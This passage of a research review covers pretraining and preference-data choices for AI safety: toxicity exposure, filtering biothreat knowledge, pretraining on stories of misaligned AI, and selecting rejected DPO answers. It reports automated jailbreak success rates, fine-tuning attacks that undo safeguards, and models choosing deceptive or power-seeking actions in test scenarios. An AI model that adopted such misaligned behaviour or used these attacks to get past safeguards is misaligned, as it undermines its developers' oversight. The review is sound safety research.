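Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in directions that overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and that more examples give toxicity a more separate direction, which later training can suppress with fewer side effects. In their toy model, a rare feature became less entangled with others as its share of the data grew. The evidence from their language models is weaker, because probes for toxicity became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

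The benefit also depended on what was done after pretraining. Toxic pretraining barely changed the result of SFT. Without further intervention, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 82% of prompts for the model pretrained on toxic data and 80% for the clean model. Steering the activations strongly away from toxicity reduced these rates to 38.5% and 46%. No test measured how fast toxicity returned after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the easier suppression also lasts longer.

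In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful documents to keep useful facts but explain the danger, and added examples of refusals. They introduced this material into the training of 1.7-billion-parameter models at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. However, those models also weren't trained on the refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on harmful content.

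### Facts that a model never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the opposite approach on factual knowledge by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of documents.

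A model could score 46% on the four-option benchmark for hazardous biology by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scored each answer separately. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear loss.

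For comparison, the researchers trained the unfiltered model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text, a method called circuit breaking. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered models on biology papers related to the benchmark. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

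This is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent than a refusal or a low likelihood would be, because the researchers tried to bring it back. But the filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, and no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. One attack on the activations also raised scores on the multiple-choice questions, possibly by teaching the model to guess better. Training on deliberately false biology gave no clear further protection and often raised the filtered models' scores.

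### Stories about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using examples of AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios came from articles that had also inspired the added documents, and others came from textbooks that had not.

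| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the ordinary discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped more. With the good examples included, removing the ordinary discussion made little further difference. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a misaligned action and decided against it, so the model still encountered the bad option. The rise from 45% to 51% after adding bad examples could partly reflect weaker preferences of any kind, since random guessing between two options gives 50%.

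After SFT and DPO, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on the ordinary amount. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier for later training to target, much as Li and colleagues argue for toxicity. However, some models that received such stories only near the end of pretraining remained more misaligned after SFT and DPO. Each version also had only one training run, and the binary questions measure only which action a model selects, not how it acts.

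A few demonstrations of unwanted behaviour can also outweigh a great deal of text explaining the rules. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with decisions that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and support for it, as before.

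*Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares a model trained on bad examples with one that wasn't. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it misaligned in other areas, and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With a system prompt about coding, it still gave many on two of the eight test questions, while GPT-4o without either round of fine-tuning gave none. The result doesn't carry over directly to rejected answers, because the training here raised the likelihood of bad text. But it shows that good examples can hide a learned tendency in most contexts without removing it from all of them.

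### Broad tendencies and precise facts

Some researchers conclude from such results that a model needs to encounter bad content to avoid it well. Others hold that it is safest for a model never to learn such content. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the answer depends on what the model should avoid. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that require no precise information. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words even if its training data contained few insults. A laboratory procedure, however, depends on details that appear in only a small part of the training data.

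The evidence mostly fits this proposal. Li and colleagues found benefits from exposure to toxic language, while *Deep Ignorance* found lasting benefits from removing technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models from an earlier study that had removed generally harmful text from pretraining. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a series of examples in the prompt could lead them to give harmful answers.

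The stories about AI fit this division less well. Misaligned behaviour is a broad tendency, yet removing discussion of AI reduced it even without good examples. The evidence for the division also comes from separate experiments with different models, model sizes and tests. A single experiment would test the proposal more directly if it removed both toxic language and hazardous facts from the same pretraining data, then applied the same DPO and fine-tuning attacks. Developers can combine both approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, then training separately for safety.

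### Choosing rejected answers

Experiments most strongly support the advice to put most of the effort into the preferred answers. Better preferred answers produced the largest gains in ordinary DPO, and D2O lost most of its benefit when instructions no longer guided the model's own answers.

Leaving secrets and specific hazardous details out of rejected answers is a precaution based on inference. Roger's password experiment shows that a model can reproduce such text under unusual conditions, but no experiment shows that ordinary DPO teaches a model a usable password or dangerous procedure. Leaving the details out does little harm to performance, because the exact quality of rejected answers has a modest effect on it.

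Instead of discarding a whole answer, developers can replace a real password, address or reaction temperature with an invented value, and could do the same with the registration number in the rejected goldfish poem. The answer is still a bad example, and any trace of the invented value in the model reveals no real information. A fixed placeholder such as "removed" is probably a worse choice, because the model could learn to avoid the placeholder instead of the harmful behaviour. Researchers have not tested these substitutions.

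It also makes sense to favour rejected answers that the model already produces. These usually contain less information that is new to the model, so it should have less to retain, though this too is an inference. Developers should still check them for facts that came from the prompt or from tools, like the bug in Roger's example.

Experiments on performance give mixed results. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs written by the model in training with pairs from a fixed dataset. Llama 3's win rate rose 9.5 points with its own pairs and 3.1 with the fixed ones. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own pairs and 12.7 from the fixed ones. But after one round on the fixed pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3.0 from more fixed ones. A developer with a weak model might therefore start with outside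 answers, after checking them for sensitive details, and switch to the model's own answers later. These experiments changed both the preferred and the rejected answers, so they don't show which caused the difference. The two answers in a pair can also be too similar when one model writes both. Filtering out such pairs, as Razin and colleagues did, reduces the risk of weakening refusals.

Preference training is the wrong way to keep a model from knowing a particular fact. The experiments on unlearning and filtering both support removing the fact from the data before pretraining. Developers have less reason to avoid recognizable bad examples of rude or toxic language, and the D2O results suggest that such examples help. Developers should use them as rejected answers, not as text for the model to reproduce with a warning attached, because *Negation Neglect* found such warnings ineffective.
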